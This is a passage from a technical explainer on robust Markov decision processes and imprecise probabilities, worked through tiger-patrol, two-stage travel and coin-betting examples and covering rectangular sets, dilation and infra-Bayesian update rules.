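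| Yearly chance of extinction without patrols | Value of never patrolling | Value of always patrolling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 7.94 | 4.67 |
| 0.14 | 5.46 | 4.67 |
| 0.2 | 4.17 | 4.67 |

A planner who replaces the range with its midpoint, 0.14, would never patrol. The two plans break even at a chance of about 0.173.

If value iteration starts from a guess of zero, the result after *k* rounds is the most that the group could guarantee with *k* years left to count. The robust choice is to patrol when at least ten years remain and to do nothing when fewer remain, because the extra safety is then not worth the cost of a patrol. The guess comes within 0.01 of the final value after 49 rounds, whereas the general guarantee, which relies only on the discount factor of 0.95, would require 120.

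The robust policy and the midpoint policy differ only if patrols cost between about 0.42 and 0.55 a year. Below that range both policies include patrols, and above it neither does. Uncertainty about the chance of extinction does not by itself justify patrols. Compared with doing nothing, always patrolling gains about 0.5 if the chance of extinction is 0.2 but loses about 3.3 if it is 0.08. Minimax regret, with regret measured against the better of these two plans at each chance of extinction, would therefore choose to do nothing.

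### A prior over the same range

A Bayesian might treat the chance of extinction without patrols as fixed but unknown, and consider every value from 0.08 to 0.2 equally likely. Like the Bayesian grower who was unsure about her soil, she averages the value of never patrolling over the range:

$$\frac{1}{0.12}\int_{0.08}^{0.2}\frac{dp}{0.05+0.95\,p}\approx 5.65.$$

This is more than the 5.46 she would get from the midpoint, even though her average chance is also exactly 0.14. Lowering the chance raises the value by more than an equal increase reduces it. Going from 0.14 to 0.08 adds 2.47, while going from 0.14 to 0.2 subtracts only 1.30.

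The difference also affects how her beliefs change. In the first year, she puts the chance of extinction at 0.14. But each year that the tigers survive without patrols is evidence that the chance is low, and after ten such years she would put it at about 0.127. If a new chance were instead drawn from the same range every year, she could learn nothing about the future from past survival. She would put the chance at 0.14 every year, and never patrolling would be worth exactly 5.46. With the assumed payoffs, she leaves the tigers unpatrolled in both cases.

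### The game against nature

The minimum in the robust Bellman equation is usually interpreted as the move of an opponent, called nature, in a zero-sum game. (Infra-Bayesian writers prefer "Murphy", after Murphy's law.) Each year, both players see the state and the agent picks an action. Nature then picks the distribution in *P*(*s*, *a*) that is worst for the agent, and chance draws the next state from it. The agent sees the new state but not the distribution.

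Nature chooses a distribution, not an outcome, so even the worst distribution it can choose gives unpatrolled tigers an 80% chance of surviving the year. The group doesn't have to believe that anything is working against it, since the game is only a way of calculating what a policy guarantees.

The modeller must still decide how much freedom to give nature. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a delivery drone. A dented blade may make the drone drift with an unknown but fixed probability, so nature should choose one distribution at the start and keep to it. Wind also pushes the drone off course, but with a probability that changes over time, so nature should be able to choose again at every step.

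For a robust MDP with separate sets for each state and action, this makes no difference to the worst case. According to Bovy and colleagues, Garud Iyengar proved in 2005 that the two versions give equal values when the horizon is finite or the agent discounts future rewards. Grand-Clément proves a similar result for a nature that can base its choices on every past state and action. Against a stationary policy, it can do no more harm than a single fixed kernel would. Once the agent's policy is fixed, nature faces an ordinary MDP, where it chooses distributions as its actions and receives the agent's losses as rewards. An ordinary MDP has a stationary optimal policy, so nature can do as much harm by making the same choice every time. In the tigers' case, no sequence of chances between 0.08 and 0.2 is worse than 0.2 every year.

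The guarantees therefore also cover environments that are not MDPs. Suppose the chance of extinction rises as prey becomes scarce, or depends on how long ago the last patrol was. As long as that chance stays between 0.08 and 0.2, never patrolling is still worth at least 4.17. A supra-MDP includes such an environment because it requires only that each year's distribution come from the set. A model that allowed only fixed chances would exclude it, just as it would exclude the case of the grower whose soil weakens a little with every harvest.

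The Bayesian's values did depend on whether the chance was fixed, because she could learn about a fixed chance. The worst-case value doesn't include any benefit from learning. Suppose the chance without patrols is really 0.08 every year. The robust group patrols for ever and only collects records about patrolled tigers, so it never finds out that it is giving up about 3.3 in value. A single year without patrols would reduce the guaranteed value by about 0.12, and a strict maxmin agent will not accept that loss to gain information. The group could still narrow the range without risking these tigers, for example by surveying connectivity or studying other populations, and then solve the equation again. Researchers who want an agent to learn from its own actions usually judge it by regret bounds instead, which the part on robust bandits explains.

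The equivalence between fixed and changing probabilities also depends on the agent seeing the state. Bovy and colleagues show that if she gets only partial observations, the two versions can have different optimal values, and whether she or nature moves first can also matter. This affects conservation work because the species that Chadès and colleagues studied are hard to detect. A group that can't be sure whether any tigers are left has to decide whether its range describes a probability that is fixed but unknown or one that can change over time.

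### Where the sets come from

The probability range for the tigers came from expert judgement about two levels of connectivity. When there are more than two possible next states, experts can set limits on each probability or compare probabilities, as in "decline is at least twice as likely as growth". *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities*, published in 1994, used sets described by linear inequalities of this kind and recommended them for statistical confidence limits and for statements of likelihood in ordinary language.

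If the probability of each next state has a simple range, the worst distribution is easy to find. For example, a population may next year be large, small or extinct, with values of 6, 4 and 0 and probabilities of 0.5 to 0.8, 0.1 to 0.4, and 0.05 to 0.15. We start with the lower limits, which add up to 0.65, and assign the remaining 0.35 to the worst outcomes first. This raises the probability of extinction by 0.10 to its limit of 0.15, and the other 0.25 goes to the small population. The worst distribution is 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15, which gives a lower expectation of 4.4. Setting every outcome to its own worst limit would not work, because the probabilities would not add up to 1.

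Sets can also come from data. Grand-Clément describes the usual construction, which starts from the observed frequencies and includes every kernel within a certain distance of them. The distance is smaller where there are more observations. Suppose records from similar populations cover 100 years without patrols and include 14 extinctions. A standard 95% confidence interval for the yearly chance of extinction runs from about 0.07 to 0.21. The upper end is above the break-even point of 0.173, so the robust policy is to patrol. With 70 extinctions in 500 years, the interval shrinks to about 0.11 to 0.17. The upper end is then just below the break-even point, so the robust policy is not to patrol. The observed frequency is 0.14 in both cases, so a planner who used only that frequency would not patrol in either.

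If the confidence region has a 95% chance of containing the true kernel, then there is at least a 95% chance that the robust policy's true value is no lower than its calculated worst case. This follows because the worst case over the region can't be higher than the true value whenever the region contains the true kernel. The 95% describes how often the method succeeds over many possible data sets, not how confident anyone should be after seeing one of them.

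The region also has to contain the whole kernel, so each interval must be wider than a separate 95% interval. With 20 uncertain state–action pairs and independent data for each, separate 95% intervals would all be correct only about 36% of the time. The guarantee assumes that all the data come from one fixed kernel, but the tigers' connectivity changes over time. A large set of past records could therefore produce a narrow interval around the average chance even if the chance in some future years lay well outside it.

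A third source is the simplification of a larger MDP. Suppose an accurate model has three states: connected, fragmented and extinct. Without patrols, the chance of extinction is 0.08 from the connected state and 0.2 from the fragmented one. A modeller who can't track connectivity merges the two living states into one. She collects the distributions from the two states, includes all their mixtures, and sums the probabilities of next states she no longer distinguishes. The merged state then has a chance of extinction between 0.08 and 0.2. If the merged states also have the same rewards, whatever a policy guarantees in the small model, it also guarantees in the large one. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) cites earlier work by Marek Petrik and Dharmashankar Subramanian that used robust MDPs to protect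 against the errors that merging introduces.

Merging makes the model smaller, but it can lead to a much worse policy. Suppose connectivity is good or bad with equal probability each year, independently of the past. A group that could see connectivity would patrol only in the bad years and earn about 6.44 on average. The robust policy for the merged model patrols every year and earns 4.67. Never patrolling also ignores connectivity but would earn 5.46, so ignoring connectivity explains only part of the loss. The rest comes from planning for a population that is always fragmented, which the merged model allows but the full model makes extremely unlikely.

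### From Satia and Lave to present algorithms

The first work on uncertain kernels used both approaches. In *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*, Satia and Lave (1973) considered a game in which nature is hostile, another in which it is helpful, and a Bayesian formulation. They solved the two games with versions of policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, and used the optimal policies from the games to bound the Bayesian value from below and above. In the tiger example, the bounds are 4.67 and 7.94, and the Bayesian value is 5.65. The 1994 article on imprecise transition probabilities added faster numerical methods for the hostile game, including successive approximation, which works like value iteration.

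Interest grew after two articles appeared in 2005, one by Iyengar and the other, *Robust control of Markov decision processes with uncertain transition matrices*, by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui. Nilim and El Ghaoui were concerned that the best policy can be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, which people often estimate poorly. Ho and colleagues credit the two articles with the first efficient ways to compute the robust Bellman update. These methods covered sets defined by intervals, a finite list of scenarios, ellipsoids, or relative entropy, which measures how far a distribution departs from an estimate.

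A robust update takes extra work because it has to search for the worst distribution. When each state and action has its own set, the agent can search separately for each action and compare the results. The search is harder when the actions in a state share a limit on the total deviation of their probabilities from the estimates. The worst case can then put all of that deviation on whichever action the agent prefers, so the agent may do best to randomise. In 2013 Wolfram Wiesemann and colleagues handled such sets with general-purpose optimisation software, which suits mainly small problems. Ho and colleagues split the update into a few simpler problems, each of which finds the distribution closest to an estimate among those that meet some condition. For several common kinds of set, they report that their algorithms run several orders of magnitude faster than commercial software, and often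 only a logarithmic factor slower than algorithms for ordinary MDPs.

Ordinary MDPs can also be written as linear programs, which standard software can solve directly. Grand-Clément and Petrik found the first convex formulation for robust MDPs in 2024. According to Ho and colleagues, it may eventually help prove that robust MDPs can be solved in polynomial time, but it relies on exponentially large coefficients and is not yet efficient in practice.

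## A two-stage journey: when one unknown cause affects several transitions

In the tiger example, only one transition was uncertain, so it made no difference that nature could choose the worst distribution separately for each state and action. This freedom matters when one unknown cause affects several transitions.

Suppose a traveller must take a ferry to a port and then a bus over a mountain pass. This season's storms follow either a northern track or a southern one, and she has no idea which. If they follow the northern track (model A), the ferry runs with probability 0.9 and the pass is open with probability 0.7. If they follow the southern track (model B), these probabilities are 0.7 and 0.9. Given the track, the two stages are independent. Arriving is worth 1 and failing is worth 0.

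Her chance of arriving is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 under model A and 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 under model B. Any weighting of the two models also gives 0.63, so the lower and upper expectations are equal, and the journey as a whole is unambiguous even though each stage is ambiguous. If the model can differ between stages, the worst case is B for the ferry and A for the pass, which lowers her chance to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

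Suppose she could hold her meeting by phone instead, which is worth 0.55 for certain. A maxmin traveller who keeps the two stages linked sets out, because 0.63 is more than 0.55. A maxmin traveller who treats the stages separately makes the call instead, and gives up 0.08 to protect herself against a combination that can't occur under either model.

The relative gap widens on longer journeys. With ten stages that alternate in the same way, the chance of arriving is about 0.10 under either model but 0.03 if nature chooses separately at each stage. Separate choices do not lower the worst case, however, if one track is worse at every stage. If the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.9 on one track and 0.7 and 0.7 on the other, the worst case would be 0.49 whether or not nature chose separately.

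### Two kinds of rectangular set

Let $\mathcal P$ be the set of transition kernels that the agent considers possible. It is (s,a)-rectangular if it has the form

$$\mathcal P=\prod_{(s,a)}\mathcal P_{sa},$$

where each state and action has its own set $\mathcal P_{sa}$, as in the tiger model. The set is s-rectangular if

$$\mathcal P=\prod_{s}\mathcal P_{s},$$

where each member of $\mathcal P_s$ specifies the distributions for all the actions in state *s* together. Nature can then still choose separately for each state, but its choices for different actions in the same state may be linked. Every (s,a)-rectangular set is also s-rectangular.

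Grand-Clément gives a test for s-rectangularity. A set of kernels is s-rectangular if and only if combining any two of its kernels, by copying one in some states and the other in the rest, always gives a kernel in the set. The traveller's two models fail this test, because combining the ferry from model B with the pass from model A gives a kernel that isn't on her list.

An agent with an s-rectangular set may need to randomise. Suppose the traveller is already at the port and can choose between the mountain pass and a coast road. On the northern track, the pass is open with probability 0.7 and the coast road with probability 0.9. On the southern track, the probabilities are swapped. If she commits to either road, she is guaranteed only a 0.7 chance of finding it open. If she tosses a fair coin to choose, her chance is 0.8 on both tracks. The coin works as a hedge, as in Raiffa's argument,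 because a single track determines both roads' probabilities and is fixed before the coin lands. With an (s,a)-rectangular set, both roads could have their worst probability at once, and the coin would guarantee only 0.7.

The best mixture can be more complicated than a fair coin flip. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, with two states, two actions and whole-number rewards, the optimal policy takes one action with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73. But if a single unknown number governs all the transitions from a state, as the storm track does here, the agent never needs to mix more than two actions in that state. Ho and colleagues add that s-rectangular sets typically lead to better policies than (s,a)-rectangular ones, for example when the set comes from data, because they limit how bad the worst case can be.

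### Why dynamic programming needs rectangularity

Dynamic programming solves a problem backwards. To use the robust Bellman equation, the traveller would first work out the worst-case value of being at the port, then use it to value the ferry crossing. This is correct for a rectangular set, because the worst choices for each state together form a kernel that belongs to the set.

The equation can give the wrong answer when the stages are linked. Suppose that in the original journey, with only the pass beyond the port, she could also stop at the port and meet a local partner, which is worth 0.75. Working backwards, going on over the pass is worth only 0.7 in the worst case, so she plans to stop. Crossing and then stopping is worth 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.525 in the worst case, less than the 0.55 she gets from phoning, so she stays at home. But crossing and then going on is worth 0.63 in the worst case.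 The equation undervalues this plan because it uses model A for the pass and model B for the ferry.

The example also shows why a policy that depends only on the current state may not be enough. Someone who starts at the port should stop there, since 0.75 is more than 0.7, but someone who starts at home should plan to go on, even though she will reach the same port and face the same pass. Once at the port, she too will be tempted to stop, which is a failure of dynamic consistency.

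Grand-Clément and his colleagues proved that the dynamic programming equation for policy evaluation, which calculates the worst-case value of a fixed policy, holds in general only for s-rectangular sets. In his notes, Grand-Clément proves a matching result for finding the best policy. If the equation gives the right answer for every choice of rewards, starting distribution and discount factor, then the set is s-rectangular, or becomes so once we add all mixtures of its kernels.

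The proof uses problems with a discount factor of zero, where only the first step counts, and the agent is equally likely to start in any state. The equation averages the worst cases found separately for each state, but the true worst case has to come from a single kernel. The two can agree only if one kernel is the worst in every state at once. If the set, with its mixtures included, is not a product, some combination of its state-by-state distributions lies outside it. We can then choose rewards that make this combination worse than every kernel inside, so the equation is too pessimistic for those rewards.

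The theorem concerns whether the equation works for all possible rewards, so the equation can still give the right answer in a particular problem, such as a journey in which one track is worse for both stages. Vineet Goyal and Grand-Clément have also studied sets in which a few underlying factors determine all the transition probabilities, and found some that remain tractable under extra assumptions about the rewards.

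Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider introduced a parallel condition in economics in 2003 and named it "rectangularity". Their agent has a set of distributions over complete histories and receives information in a known order. Suppose we take her probabilities for the next piece of news from one distribution in the set, and her beliefs after each possible piece of news from others. The set is rectangular if it always contains the combined distribution. Their model allows a separate choice at each point in a tree of information, whereas a robust MDP allows one for each state.

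To meet the condition, the traveller would have to widen her set until her chance of arriving ranged from 0.49 to 0.81. Epstein and Schneider can accept this because they distinguish the set that represents an agent's preferences from the probability laws she thinks possible. But a traveller who is sure that the storms follow one track or the other would then be phoning because of weather she has ruled out.

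### The difficulty of general sets

Without rectangularity, even evaluating a fixed policy can be hard. Ho and colleagues report that Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem showed in 2013 that finding such a policy's worst-case value is NP-hard for general sets. No known method solves every such problem in a time that grows only polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The three also showed that every optimal policy may have to randomise and depend on the whole history.

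Grand-Clément's proof reduces a known hard problem to this one. It uses a map of *n* towns joined by one-way roads. A traveller with no choices to make moves at random from town to town and earns 1 whenever she is in her home town. Nature sets the probability of each road so as to keep her away from home. The probabilities of the roads out of each town must add up to 1. So must those of the roads into it, and this second rule is the only one that links Nature's choices in different towns.

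Under this constraint, her average time to return home can't exceed *n* steps. Her value is lowest if she returns after exactly *n* steps every time, which nature can arrange only if the map has a round trip that visits each town once. If such a trip exists, her worst-case value is 1/(1 − γⁿ), where γ is the discount factor. Otherwise it is higher. A fast way to compute the worst case for any map would therefore also be a fast way to determine whether such a trip exists, which is a classic NP-hard problem. Without the constraint on incoming roads, nature would be solving an ordinary MDP.

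### Ways to keep the link

A planner can avoid the excess caution by representing the common cause directly. The main methods for the simple choice between travelling and phoning compare as follows.

| How she represents the storms | Value of travelling | Planning in larger problems |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangular set | 0.49 | Robust Bellman equation |
| List of two models, one of which holds throughout | 0.63 | Planning with a hidden state |
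| Prior over the models, one of which holds throughout | 0.63 | NP-hard |
| Prior with equal weights and a new draw at each stage | 0.64 | Ordinary dynamic programming |
| Set that shrinks with data | 0.49 at first, 0.63 once one model is left | Robust Bellman equation, solved again as the set shrinks |

A multi-environment MDP is a finite list of complete models that share the same states and actions. Nature picks one model at the start and keeps to it. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to partially observable MDPs (POMDPs), in which the agent receives observations instead of seeing the state. Its motivating case is a group of experts who disagree about how to model an endangered bird species. The paper describes rectangular methods as unsuitable or overly conservative here, because the worst model has to stay the same at every step.

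Keeping one model throughout lets the agent benefit from learning. Suppose, adapting an example from Grand-Clément, that the traveller makes the trip every week and one of two roads is permanently blocked, but she doesn't know which. If each successful trip is worth 1 and the weekly discount factor is 0.9, choosing a road by coin toss every week is worth 5 on average. Tossing the coin only in the first week, and then using the road she now knows to be open, is worth 9.5.

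This advantage disappears if she adds averages of the two kernels to her set. In one of these averages, each road is open half the time at random, so she learns nothing useful and can get no more than 5. A credal set over complete histories keeps the advantage because its mixtures represent doubt about which road is blocked, and under each of them the first trip still shows her which one it is.

Bovy and colleagues solve these problems by adding the identity of the true model to the state as a hidden part that never changes. The agent then faces a single POMDP, and nature chooses only the initial probabilities of the models. The value of any fixed plan is a linear function of these probabilities, so once the planner has a collection of good plans, she can use linear programming to find the probabilities that are worst for her, which are again a least favourable prior.

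Building the collection takes a lot of computation. Each plan consists of an action and a follow-up plan for every possible observation. With two actions and three observations, there are 2 plans for one step, 16 for two steps and 8,192 for three, although the planner can discard any plan that another always beats. For larger problems, Bovy and colleagues use an approximate method that keeps upper and lower bounds on the value and searches where the gap between them is widest.

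The traveller's guarantee of 0.63 covers only the models on her list, none of which includes a storm that disrupts both stages. If she adds a third model in which both probabilities are 0.7, her guarantee drops to 0.49 and she phones, even if she finds that model far-fetched. A Bayesian would instead give the third model a weight *w*. Her chance of arriving would then be 0.63 − 0.14*w*, so she would travel unless *w* was more than about 0.57.

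With only the original two models, a prior avoids the excess caution, and the traveller doesn't have to defend her weights because any weights give 0.63. The prior also keeps the link between the two stages after she sets out. If she starts with equal weights, a successful crossing raises her probability for the northern track from 0.5 to 0.5625, which lowers her chance of getting over the pass from 0.8 to 0.7875. That is still more than the 0.75 she would get from stopping at the port, so she goes on as planned.

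Keeping the stages linked makes the best plan harder to compute. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model drawn once and kept from one redrawn at every step. Maximising the average value is NP-hard if the model is kept, but dynamic programming solves the problem efficiently if the model is redrawn. However, redrawing removes the link between the stages, so the traveller's calculated chance rises to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The error is small and optimistic here, but if one track were bad for both stages, the true figure would be 0.65 and redrawing would underestimate it.

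A planner with a prior might still want a more cautious objective than the average value, such as the value she has a 90% chance of exceeding. Benyamine and colleagues study objectives that depend only on the probability distribution of a policy's value. They prove that, under some regularity conditions, dynamic programming is compatible with only the worst case, the best case and the average, so intermediate degrees of caution need other methods.

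Using sets that shrink with data is a compromise that takes less computation. In *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions*, Choi and Li (2025) plan for an uncrewed aircraft that gathers information at several locations. At each location it faces one of a known list of threats, such as a radar that stays on or one that switches on and off. The aircraft starts with the whole list, updates each threat's probability from what it observes, and drops threats that become implausible. In their simulations, this planner earned higher rewards and was detected less often than planners that used a fixed robust set or a single estimated model.

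While several threats remain on the list, however, the planner uses the rectangular set built from them. This set allows nature to choose a different threat for each action at a location, even though the same threat actually governs them all. The excess caution therefore disappears only as the list gets shorter, and the guarantee holds only while the true threat is still on the list.

This method would take a long time to help the traveller. If she studied the ferry's daily record before leaving, she would typically need 20 to 25 crossings before the probability of the wrong track fell from 0.5 to 0.05. She would stay at home until she dropped one of the models, even though each had given her a 63% chance of arriving all along.

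## A fair coin and a coin of unknown bias: changing a set of probabilities after evidence

The traveller could shrink her set of models by studying the ferry's record. But evidence can also turn a probability that an agent knew exactly into a range.

Suppose someone tosses two coins and keeps both covered. One coin is fair, and the other lands heads with a fixed probability *q* between 0.4 and 0.6. A bettor pays $0.50 and receives $1.10 if the coins match. The chance of a match is ½*q* + ½(1 − *q*) = ½, so the bet has an expected profit of $0.05 whatever the bias, and a maxmin bettor accepts it. The fair coin hedges the bet, as in Soares's version of Raiffa's argument.

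Now suppose the bettor uncovers the fair coin and sees heads. The coins match only if the other coin also shows heads, which has probability *q*. If she conditions every distribution in her set on this, the chance of a match runs from 0.4 to 0.6, and the bet is worth between −$0.06 and +$0.16. If she sees tails instead, the chance of a match is 1 − *q*, which has the same range. In both cases the bet's lowest value is negative, so under maxmin she refuses it.

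### The price of looking

A bettor who foresees this would rather not look, as with Soares's coin. She would pay up to five cents to keep the fair coin covered, because looking first leads her to refuse a bet worth $0.05. This could not happen to a Bayesian, because free information never lowers a Bayesian's expected utility, as I. J. Good proved in 1967. A Bayesian can always act as she would have without the information. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele have argued that part of this result holds for sets of probabilities, but it does not hold for this bettor.

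Only uncovering the fair coin lowers the bet's value. If she uncovers the coin of unknown bias instead, the fair coin still has an even chance of matching it, so the bet is still worth $0.05.

The loss arises because the worst bias is 0.4 after heads and 0.6 after tails. She refuses the bet in each case because of a different possible bias, although the unknown coin has only one. Widening her set until it was rectangular would remove the inconsistency, but only by letting the unknown coin's bias depend on how the fair coin landed. The bet would then be worth −$0.06 before she looked as well as after, and she would turn down a gain that she would get under every bias she believes possible.

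### White's coin

Dilation occurs when a probability interval widens after evidence, whatever the evidence turns out to be. The chance of a match dilates from exactly ½ to a range of 0.4 to 0.6. In 2010 the philosopher Roger White used a more extreme case to argue that rational people cannot have imprecise probabilities.

Topey's *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* retells it with two characters. Jack knows whether a proposition *p* is true, and Mark has no idea. Jack paints over a fair coin, writes "*p*" on one side and "not *p*" on the other, and tells Mark that the true statement is on the heads side. He tosses the coin and it lands with "*p*" up. Mark now knows that the coin landed heads if and only if *p* is true.

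Take a distribution in Mark's set that gives *p* a probability of *x*. The side marked "*p*" can be up because the coin landed heads and *p* is true, with probability ½*x*, or because it landed tails and *p* is false, with probability ½(1 − *x*). The probability of heads is therefore now

$$\frac{\tfrac12 x}{\tfrac12 x+\tfrac12(1-x)}=x.$$

Mark's set contains a distribution for every *x* from 0 to 1, so his probability for heads dilates from ½ to the whole range. The same happens if "not *p*" lands up.

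White objected that this violates the Reflection Principle, which Bas van Fraassen formulated in 1984. The principle is roughly that if you know what probability you will rationally give a proposition tomorrow, you should give it that probability today. Mark knows that his range for heads will be 0 to 1 however the coin lands, so by this principle he should adopt that range before the toss, even though he knows the coin is fair.

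James Joyce, who defends imprecise probabilities, replied in the same year that dilation is "entirely unavoidable" for anyone who allows them. He denied that Mark ends up with the same belief about heads in both cases. The two-coin bet shows what he meant. The distribution with *q* = 0.6 puts the chance of a match at 0.6 after heads and 0.4 after tails, and the distribution with *q* = 0.4 does the reverse. Each distribution averages to ½ over the two results, so each obeys Reflection. The two later sets cover the same interval, but the distributions that give high values in one give low values in the other.

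Topey accepts that the sets differ but denies that this matters. Reflection is about how confident Mark will be in heads, and whatever he learns, many of his other beliefs will differ too. If any such difference made the principle inapplicable, it would hardly ever apply. He also argues that Joyce's reply commits Mark to having different attitudes to *p* and to not *p* at the start, when he has no evidence about either. Joyce could probably accept that, since a distribution that gives *p* probability 0.9 gives not *p* only 0.1.

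Even if Joyce is right about belief, his reply doesn't help the maxmin bettor. Her rule uses only the lowest expected value in her current situation, which is −$0.06 after either heads or tails. To keep her five cents, she must change either her decision rule or the way she updates.

### Conditioning every distribution, or only the best predictors

There are many more ways to update a set of priors than a single prior. The full Bayesian rule conditions every distribution in the set on the observed event. The maximum-likelihood rule, which Gilboa and Schmeidler axiomatized in 1993, first discards all the distributions except those that gave the event the highest probability, then conditions the rest. The two rules give the same result for the two-coin bet, because every distribution gives the fair coin a ½ chance of heads, so none is discarded.

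Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, shows why the choice of updating rule matters. A maxmin bettor who considers every mix of black and yellow possible makes the usual choices. She prefers a bet on red to a bet on black, and a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". If she then learns that the drawn ball is not yellow, both choices become the same choice between winning on red and winning on black.

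If she conditions every distribution, the chance of red ranges from 1/3 to 1 and the chance of black from 0 to 2/3. She picks red, which reverses her second preference. Under maximum likelihood, she keeps only the distribution with no yellow balls, where red has a chance of 1/3 and black 2/3. She picks black, which reverses her first preference. She also becomes certain, from one ball, that the urn contains no yellow balls. No rule that depends only on her set and the news can preserve both preferences.

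In *Dynamic Inconsistency and Inefficiency of Equilibrium under Knightian Uncertainty*, Beissner and Zierhut (2022) cite a general result by Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff (2007) that no such rule guarantees dynamic consistency under maxmin. Their article studies a different kind of agent, introduced by Truman Bewley, who prefers one option to another only if it has a higher expected utility under every distribution in her set. For this agent, only the full Bayesian rule guarantees dynamic consistency. Before looking at the fair coin, she prefers accepting the two-coin bet to refusing it. Afterwards she has no preference, so she has no reason to withdraw the bet if she has already placed it. But she also has no reason to place it if she hasn't, and Bewley's further assumption that people stay with the status quo would leave her without the five cents.

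Beissner and Zierhut also show that maximum likelihood is the only rule that meets their condition of "ambiguity containment", which is meant to stop new information from creating new uncertainty. In the urn example, maximum likelihood keeps the chance of red at the bettor's initial 1/3. But the condition can't cover every event, because the chance of a match dilates under maximum likelihood too. They prove that no rule guarantees both containment and dynamic consistency for all sets. If the set is rectangular, the two rules give the same result and the conflict disappears.

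### Keeping the value of what did not happen

The simplest way to stay consistent is to choose a complete plan before looking and then carry it out. If the bettor plans to accept whether she sees heads or tails, she is guaranteed $0.05. Refusing in both cases gives $0, and accepting in only one has a worst case of −$0.03. She therefore plans to accept in both cases, and does so. But in a long problem, the plan has to cover every possible history.

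Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Appel developed for agents whose hypotheses leave out the true environment, includes an update rule that gives the same decisions one step at a time. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe a version for finite problems. Each member of the agent's set consists of a distribution μ, a scale λ and a constant *b*, and it gives a payoff function *f* the value λE<sub>μ</sub>[*f*] + *b*. An ordinary distribution has λ = 1 and *b* = 0. When the agent observes an event *L*, each member changes as follows:

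$$(\lambda\mu,\;b)\;\longmapsto\;\big(\lambda\mu L,\;\; b+\lambda\,\mu((1-L)\,g)\big).$$

Here μ*L* is what remains of μ after removing every history that *L* rules out, without rescaling the remaining probabilities to total 1. The function *g* gives the payoff of each complete history under the agent's plan. The second term therefore adds to the constant what the plan would have earned in the histories now ruled out, weighted by their probability.

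Suppose the fair coin shows heads and the bettor had planned to accept after tails. The tails branch had a probability of ½, and accepting there was worth 1.10(1 − *q*) − 0.50, so the constant is 0.30 − 0.55*q*. Accepting now adds ½(1.10*q* − 0.50), or 0.55*q* − 0.25, which makes the total $0.05 for every *q*. Refusing now leaves her with only the constant, which falls to −$0.03 when *q* is 0.6, so she accepts.

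If her plan was to refuse after tails, the constant is zero. Accepting now is worth −$0.03 in the worst case, when *q* is 0.4, and refusing is worth $0, so she refuses.

| Update rule, after the fair coin shows heads | Accept | Refuse | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition every distribution | −$0.06 | 0 | Refuse |
| Maximum likelihood | −$0.06 | 0 | Refuse |
| Infra-Bayesian, plan to accept after tails | +$0.05 | −$0.03 | Accept |
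| Infra-Bayesian, plan to refuse after tails | −$0.03 | 0 | Refuse |

The last step is to shift and rescale the infra-Bayesian values so that a payoff of 0 is worth 0 and a guaranteed payoff of 1 is worth 1. Accepting is then worth +$0.16 under the first plan and −$0.06 under the second, and refusing is worth 0 under both. The choices stay the same, and the values under the second plan now match those from ordinary conditioning.

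The constant matters because it varies with the bias. A high *q* makes the tails branch worse and the heads branch better, and the constant preserves this offset after tails has become impossible. An agent with one distribution has only one constant, which raises or lowers all her options equally, so the rule reduces to Bayes' rule for her, as Aryal and colleagues point out. They also note that the update maps straight lines to straight lines, so a program needs to track only the extreme members of the set, here *q* = 0.4 and *q* = 0.6.

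The rule also preserves both of Ellsberg's choices when the bettor learns that the ball is not yellow. In the first pair, yellow would have paid nothing, so the constant is zero and she still picks red. In the second, yellow would have paid $100, so the constant grows with the number of yellow balls. Each additional yellow ball replaces a black one, so before the final rescaling a bet on black is worth two-thirds of $100 for every mix. A bet on red can be worth as little as a third of $100, when there are no yellow balls, so she picks black.

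The drawback is that the bettor's choice depends on something that did not happen. Two people can see the same coin, hold the same set of probabilities and get the same offer, yet one should accept and the other refuse only because they had different plans for tails. This is one of the behaviors Al-Najjar and Weinstein called irrational. The bettor also may not know, and might never find out, whether the bookmaker would have offered the bet after tails. If he would have, she should accept. If he offers it only after heads, she should refuse because nothing offsets a low *q*.

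The rule also doesn't improve a bad plan. If someone mistakenly refused the bet after tails, refusing after heads becomes best too. In the rule's favour, a bettor who plays 1,000 rounds and always accepts can expect to gain about $50 whatever the bias, while one who conditions every distribution and applies maxmin each time gains nothing. This argument is weaker for a single round, because once the coin has landed heads, the bettor can no longer receive the gain that was supposed to make up for a bad bias.

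### Belief inertia

Dilation widens a range, but conditioning can also leave it unchanged. Suppose the bettor watches 1,000 tosses of the unknown coin and sees 500 heads. Under a distribution that fixes *q* at 0.4, the tosses are independent, so the next toss still has a 0.4 chance of heads, and the chance likewise stays at 0.6 under the distribution that fixes *q* at 0.6. If she conditions every distribution, her range is still 0.4 to 0.6.

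Maximum likelihood would leave her with only *q* = 0.5, but after a single toss that landed heads it would have left her with only 0.6. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the compromise of discarding distributions that gave the evidence an extremely low probability. If she drops every bias that made the 1,000 results less than a tenth as likely as the best bias did, her range shrinks to about 0.466 to 0.534. The same rule would remove no biases after a single toss. However, she has to choose the threshold of a tenth herself, because it doesn't follow from the evidence.

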